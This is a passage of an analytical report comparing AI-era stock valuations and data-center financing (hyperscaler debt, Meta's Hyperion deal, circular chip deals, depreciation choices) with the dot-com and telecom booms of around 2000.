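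This result depends partly on how earnings are defined. NYU's series seems to leave out one-off charges, which makes profits look higher. The trailing price-earnings ratios that US500, a market data site, lists for the same dates imply that earnings grew about 9.5 percent a year in the AI boom and 10.4 percent in the 1990s. With these figures, earnings account for 47 percent of the recent rise in share prices and 43 percent of the earlier one, a small difference in the IMF's favor.

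The starting date matters more. Shares fell by about a fifth in 2022, so part of the later rise in the ratio was a recovery. If both periods start a year earlier, earnings explain 76 percent of the rise in share prices in the AI era and 57 percent in the dot-com era. This supports Adrian and Gourinchas, although even then earnings grew more slowly than in the 1990s. They may also have used forecast earnings or a broader set of companies.

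For comparison, J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that since 1989 earnings growth has supplied 56 percent of the S&P 500's returns, rising price-to-earnings ratios 25 percent and dividends 19 percent. Excluding dividends, earnings growth supplied about 69 percent of returns. The dot-com boom, counted from the end of 1994, and the AI boom, counted from the end of 2022, therefore both relied on rising ratios far more than usual.

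During the AI boom, the share of the S&P 500's return that came from earnings rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, according to *The S&P 500’s Rally Isn’t Running on Fumes* by Pandit, a strategist at JPMorgan. Pandit called this a sturdier foundation for share prices.

In 1999, the last full year before the crash, the S&P 500 rose 19.5 percent and its earnings rose 16.7 percent. By the same calculation, on NYU's figures, earnings accounted for 87 percent of that gain. A gain that comes mostly from earnings is therefore not a reliable sign of safety. A market that is already expensive when the year begins stays expensive if prices only keep up with profits, and investors have no protection if profits then fall.

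The evidence that earnings support share prices is stronger among the AI companies themselves. Pandit attributes 64 percent of the Magnificent 7's return since November 2022 to earnings growth. JPMorgan attributes to AI-related shares 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns and slightly more of its earnings growth, 80 percent, according to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*. In the dot-com boom, many of the companies whose shares rose fastest had no profits.

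### March 2000 and January 2026 side by side

The forward price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was 22.2 on January 16, three days before Gourinchas's remark, according to Butters (2026) in *Earnings Insight*, a weekly report from the data company FactSet. The ratio had peaked at around 25 in March 2000, according to LPL Financial's *Fiber Optics vs. Data Centers*. The two CAPE figures are from CaixaBank Research's *Innovation, expectations and vertigo*, and the dot-com figures for the technology sector and the ten largest companies are from The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*.

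| Measure | Around March 2000 | Around January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward price-earnings ratio | about 25 | 22.2 | 11% lower |
| Trailing price-earnings ratio (year-end) | 28.4 | 25.2 | 11% lower |
| CAPE | 44.2 (December 1999) | 39.9 | 10% lower |
| Forward ratio, technology sector | about 50 | 26.2 | 48% lower |
| Dividend yield (year-end) | 1.14% | 1.15% | about the same |
| Market value to GDP | 140–150% | 226% | 50–60% higher |
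| Ten largest companies' share of the index | about 27% | about 40% | nearly 50% higher |

The two best-known ratios, CAPE and the forward ratio, were both about a tenth below their dot-com peaks, though people often cited the forward ratio as the milder one. The post *SP500 CAPE at 40* on the economics blog Econbrowser uses a slightly lower peak of 24 for the forward ratio, which would put January's market even closer to the peak. On US500's figures, the trailing ratio was 31.0 at the end of 2025, above its level of 29.0 at the end of 1999.

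The ratios' reputations differ largely because people compare them with different periods. FactSet compares the forward ratio with its averages for the past five and ten years, 20.0 and 18.8, when shares were already expensive. People compare CAPE with a much longer history, in which a reading of 40 is very rare. When it passed 40 in November 2021, Fortune (2021) found only 21 earlier months that high in almost 150 years, all between January 1999 and September 2000. Shares fell by about a fifth in 2022 and then recovered, so a reading of 40 does not always precede a crash.

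CAPE also looks worse because it divides the price by a smaller earnings figure. In January 2026, analysts' forecast of earnings was about 80 percent higher than the ten-year average that CAPE uses. Investors who dismiss CAPE are right that this makes it out of date, but it was just as out of date in 2000, when forecasts were nearly 80 percent above the average. On NYU's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, earnings were 47 percent above their ten-year average in 2025 and 52 percent above it in 1999. The objection is a reason to distrust the level of CAPE, but it does little to distinguish 2026 from 2000.

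How much this matters to an investor depends on whether high ratios last. Advisor Perspectives (2025) estimates a return of 6.8 percent a year if valuations stay where they are, made up of expected earnings growth of 5.6 percent and a dividend yield of 1.2 percent. The *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast* (2026) starts from the CAPE of 39.9 and predicts a return of 1.3 percent a year over ten years. With the same earnings growth, the price-earnings ratio would have to fall by about 40 percent over the decade to produce the lower return.

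Interest rates are a better reason to think that shares were less overpriced than in 2000. According to Econbrowser, the real ten-year yield, the return on long-term government bonds after expected inflation, was about 1.8 percentage points lower than just before 2000. When safe bonds pay less, it makes sense to pay more for shares. The earnings yield, which is the inverse of the CAPE, was 2.5 percent at a CAPE of 39.9, compared with 2.3 percent at the earlier peak of 44.2. Relative to bonds, shares therefore yielded about two percentage points more than at that peak.

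But this defense holds only while rates stay low. CaixaBank Research finds that since 2019, a quarter-point rise in the real ten-year yield over a year has coincided with a fall of around 3 percent in the forward ratio. If real yields returned to their 2000 level and that relationship held over so large a move, which is a big assumption, the ratio would drop by about a fifth, to around 18.

### Why market value to GDP looked so much worse

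Listed companies' profits had grown much faster than the economy since 2000, so market value was far higher relative to GDP than in the dot-com boom, even though most price-earnings ratios were lower. Dividing the ratio of market value to GDP by NYU's price-earnings ratios puts profits at about 5 percent of GDP in 2000 and 9 percent in 2026, while using US500's ratios puts them at about 5 and 7 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio to the whole market and include profits from abroad.

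American companies' profits were already very high relative to the economy when the AI boom began, and this did more to keep price-to-earnings ratios down than any unusual growth in profits since 2022. Profits could therefore fall a long way before returning to their 2000 share of the economy.

Price-earnings ratios had come down the most for the largest technology companies. CaixaBank Research calculates that the Magnificent 7 traded at around 40 times trailing earnings and 30 times forward earnings, compared with 69 and 59 for the seven largest technology companies at the dot-com peak. The forward comparison isn't quite fair, because it uses analysts' forecasts for 2026 but the profits companies went on to report for 2000, which were probably lower than the forecasts of the time. The trailing figures don't have this problem and still show a large gap.

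BNY, a US bank, compares the technology sector's price-earnings ratio with that of the S&P 500. The sector's ratio was 2.4 times the index's in the dot-com era and about 1.6 times in the AI boom.

Technology shares were much cheaper than in 2000, but the index as a whole was only about a tenth cheaper on most price-earnings measures. Technology and the other large AI companies made up more of the index than in 2000, and many other shares, which had been cheap then, had also become expensive. CaixaBank Research gives the examples of industrial companies that build data centers, and banks and other financial firms. The financial firms' trailing price-earnings ratio was more than 18, close to the top tenth of its range.

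Some of the steepest increases in valuation were among suppliers to data centers. Ben James of the investment firm Baillie Gifford says in *The big question for 2026* (Jones, 2026) that these companies' price-to-sales ratios had risen by about 130 percent on average since May 2023, compared with about 18 percent for the rest of the index. The ratio for Western Digital, which makes data storage, had risen 432 percent. These shares may have been the most overvalued in the market, which an average over 500 companies does not show.

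### Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

Investors often compare Nvidia with Cisco because each sold the equipment for its boom and was for a time the world's most valuable company. Cisco's shares traded at more than 200 times trailing earnings, compared with less than 50 for Nvidia, according to Ren and Reinicke.

| | Cisco | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Results for | fiscal year to July 2000 | four quarters to October 2025 |
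| Revenue | $18.9 billion | $187 billion |
| Net profit | $2.7 billion | $99 billion |
| Profit per dollar of revenue | 14 cents | 53 cents |
| Market value | about $555 billion (March 2000) | about $4.5 trillion (mid-January 2026) |
| Price ÷ revenue | 29 | 24 |
| Price ÷ profit | about 208 | about 45 |

Cisco's fiscal year ended a few months after the peak, so its true trailing ratio in March 2000 was probably a little higher. Jones's figure of 135 is much lower, perhaps because it excludes the cost of Cisco's many acquisitions, but it is still three times Nvidia's ratio.

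Cisco would have needed a profit of $22 billion, more than its entire revenue, to trade at 25 times earnings at its March 2000 share price. Nvidia needed $180 billion for the same multiple at its January 2026 price, less than double what it had just earned. Nvidia later reported a profit of more than $120 billion for the fiscal year that ended that month, according to The Next Web, which lowers the January price to about 38 times earnings.

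Investors paid $29 for each dollar of Cisco's sales and $24 for each dollar of Nvidia's, so nearly all of the gap between their price-earnings ratios comes from Nvidia's higher profit margin. If competition or cheaper chips halved that margin, the same share price would be about 90 times earnings, even if sales did not fall. Some of Nvidia's largest customers were already designing their own chips.

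This can happen quickly. In the fiscal year to July 2001, Cisco's revenue rose another 18 percent, to $22.3 billion, but the company lost $1 billion, partly because it wrote off more than $2 billion of parts and equipment that it no longer expected to sell.

### How solid the earnings were

In October 2025, John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics pointed out that the year's rise in share prices had come from higher earnings forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that the forward price-earnings ratio had risen only from 22.3 to 22.6 since January. According to The Next Web, by the spring of 2026 Higgins was distinguishing a "stock bubble" from a "fundamental bubble", which is built on earnings growth. In a fundamental bubble, price-earnings ratios look moderate until profits stop growing.

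The most obvious weakness was that much of the profit came from a few buyers. Nvidia disclosed that two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these two may not have been the final buyers. But most of the demand came from the hyperscalers, the largest data center operators. Ren and Reinicke reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were likely to raise their combined capital spending by 34 percent over the next year, to about $440 billion.

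These buyers and sellers are in the same index, but accounting rules treat them differently. Suppose Microsoft buys $100 of chips and spreads the cost over five years. At its recent margin, Nvidia reports about $53 of profit at once, while Microsoft deducts $20 in the first year. Ignoring tax, the S&P 500's profits rise by about $33 before Microsoft has earned anything from the chips. If Microsoft then stops buying, Nvidia immediately loses the profit from those sales, but Microsoft still deducts $20 a year for four more years. A spending boom therefore raises the index's earnings while it lasts and lowers them afterwards, whether or not AI turns out to be useful.

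Less worried investors replied that the buyers were not speculators. Jones describes the hyperscalers as profitable, established companies that were fully using their new data centers as soon as they opened, unlike the telecom carriers that laid cable years ahead of demand. The Next Web similarly argues that hyperscalers use much of the capacity themselves and that their cloud customers pay by usage, so revenue arrives as the capacity is used. These arguments answer the fear of empty data centers well, but they are less convincing on whether the prices customers pay will cover the cost.

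High profit margins were another concern. Butters estimated that companies in the S&P 500 kept 12.8 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with a five-year average of 12.1 cents. A return to that average would be a fairly small problem on its own, cutting earnings by about 5 percent and raising the forward price-earnings ratio from 22.2 to 23.5. But the high margins were concentrated in technology, which kept 28.5 cents compared with an average of 24.7. Only technology and materials had wider margins than a year before, and margins had narrowed in eight of the eleven sectors.

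BNY replies that technology companies are better businesses than they were. As a share of revenue, their free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was 2 percentage points above the index average in 1999 and is now about 11 points above it. In Jones's article, David Aujla of Invesco puts the net margins of the large technology companies at around 30 percent, nearly twice those of dot-com firms. These figures are convincing about the past, but much of that strength reflects years when software and advertising needed little equipment, and the same companies are now spending heavily on buildings and chips.

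Forecasts assumed that profit margins would widen further. According to Butters, analysts expected earnings to grow 14.9 percent in 2026 and revenue 7.3 percent. That would require profit per dollar of revenue, already above its average, to rise by about 7 percent, from roughly 13 cents to 14. Analysts also expected earnings growth to accelerate during the year, reaching 18.4 percent in the fourth quarter. That seems unlikely without continued spending on AI, since Nvidia alone raised the technology sector's earnings growth from 18.0 to 25.9 percent in the latest quarter.

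CaixaBank Research found the earnings forecasts ambitious but consistent with past growth. Analysts expected the Magnificent 7's earnings per share to grow by 24.4 percent over 12 months, and their profits had grown by an average of 24.7 percent a year since 2017. The 8 percent growth expected for the other companies was also close to their past average.

Earnings growth exceeded even the optimists' expectations. Earnings for the fourth quarter of 2025 grew 14.2 percent, compared with the 8.3 percent analysts had expected at the end of December, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). By spring, the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 had almost doubled to nearly 28 percent, Zawya reported. Pandit and Aliaga (2026) report in *Equities* that expected growth for the whole year rose from 15 percent to 33 percent by mid-November. If that forecast proves right, investors in mid-January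 were paying about 19 times what companies would earn in 2026, rather than 22.

Some of those profits were less dependable than they looked. The brokerage Webull notes that Amazon and Alphabet reported large gains in the second quarter of 2026 because their stakes in the AI developer Anthropic had risen in value. Those gains did not come from customers, and a lower valuation of Anthropic would reverse them. The memory-chip maker Micron earned $28.2 billion in the quarter to May, up from $1.89 billion a year earlier. Memory prices rise sharply in shortages and usually fall once manufacturers have built more factories.

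One year of strong earnings is little guide to how a boom will end. According to NYU's figures, earnings rose 17 percent in 1999 and 9 percent in 2000, then fell 31 percent in 2001. If 2026 earnings had missed January's forecasts by as much as 2001 earnings missed those of March 2000, the S&P 500 would have been trading at about 35 times earnings.

The S&P 500's earnings left out most of the losses at AI developers such as OpenAI, which wasn't listed. They included the profits that chipmakers and cloud companies made from OpenAI, but only the part of its losses that Microsoft, a large shareholder, reported. According to Ren and Reinicke, OpenAI was unprofitable and had promised to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure. In Jones's article, Jamie Mills O'Brien, a fund manager at Aberdeen, calls OpenAI's commitments "highly unrealistic".

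The S&P 500 also left out most of the loss-making dot-coms in 2000, many of which were listed only on the Nasdaq, so the comparison is fair in this respect. The companies in the index earned more than $2 trillion a year, so even a $50 billion loss at the developers would have directly offset only about 2 percent of that. The larger danger was that the developers would run out of money and stop buying, which would cut the profits other companies made from their spending.

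### How far January's market was from 2000

Gourinchas's "not yet" was correct for the S&P 500 on the forward ratio, CAPE and NYU's trailing ratio, but not on US500's trailing ratio. It was correct by a wide margin for the large technology companies. It would have been wrong if applied to the ratio of market value to GDP or to concentration, though both are better measures of how much damage a fall could do than of whether prices were too high.

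The IMF put the overvaluation at "about half" that of the dot-com boom, which is less than price-earnings ratios alone suggest. *Highest Forward 12-Month P/E Ratio For the S&P 500* (Butters 2025) gives a 25-year average of 16.3 for the forward ratio. The market was about 53 percent above that average in March 2000 and 36 percent above it in January 2026, which is two thirds as far. Lower interest rates could account for the difference between two thirds and a half. If so, the IMF's estimate depended on bond yields as well as on the earnings that Adrian and Gourinchas stressed.

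Goldman Sachs estimated that the extra profits AI might bring to US companies were worth roughly $9 trillion in today's money. AI-related companies gained about $19 trillion in market value between November 2022 and roughly the end of 2025, so investors seem to have priced in about twice the benefit that the bank estimated. Goldman Sachs warns that its estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and some of the gain had nothing to do with AI, since Apple, for example, still mostly sells phones.

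Valuations were also close to their dot-com peak. If earnings and forecasts had stayed the same, an 11 to 13 percent rise in share prices would have taken both CAPE and the forward ratio to their 2000 highs, a smaller rise than the S&P 500's 16 percent in 2025.

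## Who was paying for the boom at the start of 2026

By January 2026 Gourinchas had qualified his October claim that the AI boom was "not financed by debt". Company accounts for 2025 show that the largest technology companies still brought in enough cash to pay for their data centers. But they were borrowing far more than a year earlier, and some of the largest debts did not appear in their accounts.

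### Cash flow and borrowing in 2024 and 2025

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs and taxes. What remains after capital spending is free cash flow. A company with positive free cash flow could have paid for all its investment without borrowing. The annual results of Amazon and Meta (2026) give these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | Amazon 2024 | Amazon 2025 | Meta 2024 | Meta 2025 |
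|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 115.9 | 139.5 | 91.3 | 115.8 |
| Capital spending | 77.7 | 128.3 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow | 67% | 92% | 43% | 62% |
| Free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | 52.1 | 43.6 |
| Long-term debt at year-end | 52.6 | 65.6 | 28.8 | 58.7 |

Both companies covered their investment from operating cash flow, but it took 79 percent of that cash in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2024. Amazon was spending nearly all of its operating cash flow, although its figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment as well as data centers. It reported free cash flow of only $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March 2026.

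Companies with cash left over were also borrowing. Alphabet had free cash flow of $73.3 billion in 2025, yet its long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion, according to the broker Rivkin's note *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $128 billion left after paying for their investment but still added about $79 billion of long-term debt.

In 2025 Meta spent $26.2 billion buying back its own shares, $5.3 billion on dividends, $18.4 billion on taxes on employees' share awards and $18.3 billion on stakes in unlisted companies. Together these came to $68 billion, well above its free cash flow of $43.6 billion. Meta raised $29.9 billion of debt and ended the year with $81.6 billion in cash and securities. The debt can't meaningfully be assigned to either data centers or buybacks, because money is interchangeable. Without the buybacks, Meta could have ended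 the year with the same cash and less than $4 billion of new debt.

Industry totals can also mislead, because one company's surplus does not fund another's investment. Suppose one company brings in $100 billion and invests $60 billion, while another brings in $20 billion and invests $50 billion. Together they bring in $10 billion more than they invest, but the second company still has to find $30 billion elsewhere. Alphabet and Meta were like the first company, and Oracle and the AI developers were closer to the second.

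Nine days after Gourinchas's remark, Meta said it planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. The low end of that range was about equal to its operating cash flow in 2025. Gourinchas's warning that planned investment would "vastly exceed" cash flow was too strong for Meta, whose operating cash flow had grown 27 percent in 2025 and would reach about $147 billion with another year of such growth.

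### The BIS bulletin of January 7

In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) described a shift from cash flow to debt. They published it 12 days before Gourinchas's remark as a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that central banks own and that also does research for them. The views were their own, not the bank's.

The three economists' investment figures cover the United States, one of the few countries with detailed enough data. The Census Bureau publishes spending on data center construction, and the economists assumed that the equipment inside costs three times as much as the building. By this estimate, investment in data centers and in factories for chips and electronics was about 1 percent of GDP by mid-2025. Total investment in information technology had reached 5 percent of GDP, above its peak in 2000. This supports Gourinchas's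 spoken claim of an "all-time high", though the BIS total also includes buildings.

They also found that nearly all of the investment in the 1990s came from companies that used information technology, whereas in the AI boom it came from the companies that produce it. Fewer companies were therefore paying for the boom, and data centers alone could cost $100 billion to $225 billion more a year within five years.

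Aldasoro and colleagues counted Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as AI firms. These companies had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies, so they had room to borrow. Recently, their free cash flow had fallen below their capital spending, which means that investment was taking more than half of their operating cash flow. This does not by itself indicate a shortfall.

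The companies could have sold new shares, but Aldasoro and colleagues thought this might be slow and expensive, because AI share prices were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Bonds, loans and leases spread the cost of a data center over the years in which it earns money.

Private credit was the fastest-growing source of funding. Private credit funds negotiate each loan directly with the borrower and usually keep it until it is repaid, so they can accept construction delays or uncertain power supplies more easily than bond investors. Over about a decade, their outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1 percent of all private credit loans to almost 8 percent. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

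The $200 billion loan total, however, uses a different definition of AI companies, which includes every borrower that the data company PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, "big data" or cloud technology. The average loan was $169 million, so the total would be roughly 1,200 loans, probably including many to ordinary software companies. The figure shows that lenders were keen on the sector, but it does not measure how much debt paid for data centers.

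### Why the loans looked cheap beside the shares

AI companies paid about the same interest rates on private credit as other borrowers, averaging 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. Their loans lasted about as long, 4.7 years compared with 4.8, and lenders asked them for collateral about as often. The difference in rates remained insignificant after the BIS economists controlled for loan size and the borrower's age and location.

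Lenders thus seemed to consider AI companies ordinary risks, while shareholders expected exceptional profits from them. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows.

A third possibility is that high share prices and ordinary loan rates are both reasonable, because lenders don't share in a company's gains as shareholders do. Suppose a company owes $100 million and will be worth $500 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If its value in success rises to $5 billion, the shareholders' potential payoff rises from $400 million to $4.9 billion. The lender can still get back only $100 million plus interest, so it has no reason to charge a different rate unless the chance of failure changes.

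The comparison also mixes two groups of companies. The high share prices belong mainly to giants such as Nvidia and Microsoft, while private credit funds lend mostly to small and medium-sized companies. The gap is a reason to look closely at how these funds judge risk, but it is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake.

Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to the economy and the financial system "moderate". The rise in AI investment was modest compared with earlier investment booms, and loans to AI companies made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending. Some funds may have been much more exposed, since only about a fifth of them lent to AI companies. If the 5 percent also counts funds with no AI loans, those that did lend to AI companies could have had about a quarter of their loans there on average.

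They also warned that some deals moved debt off companies' balance sheets, and wrote that "leverage does not disappear by being out of sight". The subheading of *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, suggested that this hidden leverage might dispel the idea that the sector posed only moderate risks.

### Oracle's $18 billion of bonds

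Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on September 24, 2025, less than three weeks before Gourinchas said the boom was not financed by debt. Ren and Reinicke reported that Oracle's shares fell 5.6 percent the next day and were down 37 percent by early January.

This does not prove that the borrowing caused the fall. Two weeks before the sale, Oracle's shares had jumped 36 percent in one day on news of huge cloud contracts, so part of the later decline simply reversed that gain. Investors also had broader doubts about AI in November.

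The five hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), but lenders were beginning to distinguish between borrowers. The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders in case a borrower defaults, rose most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. Investors were much more comfortable with Alphabet, placing orders for more than $100 billion when it sold $20 billion of bonds early in 2026.

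Much more borrowing was expected. The French bank Société Générale estimated that Meta, Alphabet and Oracle would need to raise a combined $86 billion in 2026, according to Ren and Reinicke.

Most of the hyperscalers' bonds had maturities of more than five years, which gave the companies some protection. A company that has borrowed for ten years does not have to find new lenders in the middle of a crash, but it still has to pay the interest even if its data centers earn less than it hoped.

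### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion is a data center campus in Louisiana that will use about 2 gigawatts of power. Meta will be its only tenant, but a separate company owes the debt that finances it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a March draft of a Brookings paper, describes the arrangement in detail.

In October 2025 Meta sold 80 percent of the project to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and kept the rest. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). Meta will rent the campus from 2029, and its rent will repay the bondholders by 2049.

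Lenders wanted 20 years of certain rent, but Meta did not want to commit itself for so long to a building that might become outdated. So Meta signed five consecutive leases of four years each and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the venture sells the property, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. With a guarantee of $20 billion and a sale at $12 billion, for example, Meta would owe $8 billion. (These two figures are invented.)

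This gives Meta less freedom than it seems to. Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing has collapsed, and that is also when a used data center would sell for the least.

Accounts of the deal differ slightly on the money:

- **Blue Owl's payment.** Van Nieuwerburgh gives about $2.5 billion, and The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* gives about $3 billion. Meta's accounts for the fourth quarter include a "Venture distribution" of $2.55 billion, which is probably the cash it received from the deal.
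- **The debt.** Van Nieuwerburgh's paper has $27 billion, and a summary of his talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance has $27.3 billion.
- **The leverage.** Van Nieuwerburgh divides $27 billion of debt by an asset value of $30 billion to get 90 percent. The Wall Street Journal reports that Meta kept its 20 percent in return for $1.3 billion it had already spent. If that counts as equity alongside $3 billion from Blue Owl, the ratio is about 86 percent.

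On any of these figures, lenders provided nearly all the money. Meta's own debt was about 25 percent of its capital at book value.

The arrangement also costs more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet pays 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. One point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, which would add up to about $6.5 billion by 2049 if the venture weren't repaying the debt gradually, so the actual total will be lower. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of more than $5 billion fits better with the 1.2 points he gave in his Princeton talk.

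He thinks Meta accepted this cost to protect its share price. Investors value Meta like a software company that needs little equipment, and $27 billion of new debt might have made them reconsider. Under American accounting rules, Meta does not yet have to record either the future rent or the guarantee as a liability, although it will certainly owe one or the other. This explanation is plausible, but investors would have had to overlook a debt that newspapers had reported widely. Meta may also simply have wanted the option to leave.

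Debt paid for 90 percent of the project, but the bondholders should get their money back as long as Meta can pay, whether or not anyone needs the data center. The AI risk therefore falls mostly on Meta's shareholders, as Gourinchas expected in October.

Hyperion accounts for a small part of the hyperscalers' lease commitments. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the credit rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. The companies' reported debt therefore left out most of these commitments. The payments are spread over many years, so they are not equivalent to $970 billion of debt due now.

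Averages can also make the borrowing look safer than it is. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, with $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money and let others borrow for the building. If lenders provide 75 percent of the $2.6 billion, debt is only 24 percent of the cost of the campus. But those lenders have a claim on a building that is 75 percent debt-financed and may be worth little if nobody wants to put computers in it.

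### Circular financing: Nvidia and CoreWeave

One of the IMF staff's worries in January was circular deals, which can take several forms. In an example from the BIS, reported by Quartz (2026), chipmakers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing power from them.

Money can circulate between Nvidia and CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power. According to Chicago Booth, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025 to buy, until early 2032, any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others.

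Suppose CoreWeave borrows $80, adds $20 of its own and buys $100 of chips:

1. Nvidia receives the $100 and, at its recent margin, reports about $53 of profit.
2. CoreWeave rents the chips to customers for $30 a year and uses the rent to repay its lender.
3. If customers want only two thirds of the capacity, Nvidia rents the rest for $10 a year.
4. CoreWeave still collects $30 and keeps paying its lender.

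After five years, Nvidia would have given back $50, nearly all of the profit it reported at the start. The lender would have lost nothing, which is why the promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow. (Only the $53 margin is real, and the actual agreement has its own terms and limits.)

If demand fell, Nvidia would lose new orders just as it had to start paying for empty capacity. Lucent faced the same double risk when it lent to telecom carriers.

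The CoreWeave agreement alone was too small to threaten Nvidia. The full $6.3 billion, spread over more than six years, was about 3 percent of one year of Nvidia's revenue. Circular deals can also be good business if customers outside the circle eventually pay for the computing power. A chipmaker probably knows better than a bank how long its chips will remain useful, so it makes sense for the chipmaker to take some of the risk that they become obsolete.

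The danger grows when companies make many such deals and disclose few of the terms. The BIS warned that such limited disclosure is common and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell how much demand comes from users and how much from suppliers' own money.

Circular deals can also raise reported profits without bringing in cash. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its cloud customers, and recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on it in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's net income rose from $17.1 billion to $30.3 billion that quarter, and the gain would account for roughly the whole increase after tax.

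### How the life of a chip changes profits

Adrian and Gourinchas pointed out that companies choose how many years to assume a chip will last, and this choice can change their profits a great deal. A longer estimate raises profits by lowering depreciation, the part of the chip's cost that a company deducts each year, but it doesn't change the cash the company earns.

Take $6 billion of chips that bring in $2.5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs, and ignore tax:

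| | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash earned each year | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Depreciation each year | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Profit in each of years 1 to 3 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Profit in each of years 4 to 6, if the chips earn as much as before | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total profit if the chips last six years | $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
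| Total profit if they are worthless after three | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion, after a write-off of $3.0 billion |

The totals are always the same, but in the first three years the company with the longer estimate reports three times as much profit. At 25 times earnings, investors would value its chips at $37.5 billion and the other company's identical chips at $12.5 billion. If the chips became worthless after three years, the first company would have to report at once the $3 billion of costs it had put off.

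A longer estimate may be right, because older chips can still do simpler work after newer ones arrive. Writing them off in three years would then understate the company's profits. But while the boom continues, a long estimate benefits companies that buy huge numbers of chips every year, because most of their chips are new.

Meta spent $72.2 billion on investment in 2025 but deducted only $18.6 billion for depreciation, so most of the cost of that investment had yet to reduce its profits. If two thirds of the spending went on chips, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, depreciation on them would be about $8 billion a year if spread over six years, or $16 billion a year over three. The difference is about a tenth of Meta's operating profit in 2025.

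Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that frequent chip upgrades would reduce profit margins and require significant additional debt. A company that replaces its chips every three years may still be paying for one set when it buys the next. The average private credit loan to an AI company lasts 4.7 years, so a lender that accepted chips with a three-year life as collateral could have worthless collateral for more than a year.

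### How the borrowing compared with the telecom boom

Van Nieuwerburgh puts US investment in telecom and fiber from 1996 to 2003 at about 0.8 percent of GDP a year. If the carriers borrowed two thirds of that, they added debt worth roughly 0.5 percent of GDP a year.

The hyperscalers' bonds and Hyperion's debt came to about $130 billion in 2025, or 0.4 percent of US GDP. This suggests that AI borrowing was already close to the average pace of telecom borrowing, relative to the economy. The comparison is rough, because some of the bonds may have replaced older debt and the total leaves out smaller AI companies.

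The borrowers were much stronger, however. Amazon and Meta could each have repaid their long-term debt with about six months of operating cash flow. With Hyperion's debt included, Meta would have needed about nine months. Ren and Reinicke note that the AI giants had less debt relative to their earnings than WorldCom did.

Across the economy, companies' income and spending were close to balance in the third quarter of 2025, according to Haver Analytics. In the dot-com years, companies had run a deep deficit. The recent figures are reassuring, but they stop just before Meta and Alphabet sold most of their 2025 bonds.

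In one respect AI lenders were in a worse position than telecom lenders had been, because AI chips lose their value much faster than fiber-optic cable. The cable stayed useful for decades, so companies that bought it cheaply from bankrupt carriers could still make money from it. Lenders who seized AI chips after a crash would have little time to recover their money.

By January 2026 it was no longer accurate to say that the boom was "not financed by debt", and Gourinchas had stopped saying it. The claim was already too strong the previous October, since Oracle had just sold its bonds and Meta's two large deals followed within weeks. At both dates, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were paying for their AI investment mostly with cash.

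Gourinchas's conclusion that shareholders would take most of the losses was still reasonable for the hyperscalers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh writes that they were in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. If a developer failed, the hyperscaler would still owe rent on the data center, so its shareholders would lose money before the lenders did. Lenders to companies without such a creditworthy tenant lacked comparable protection.

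## Why a smaller overvaluation could still do large damage

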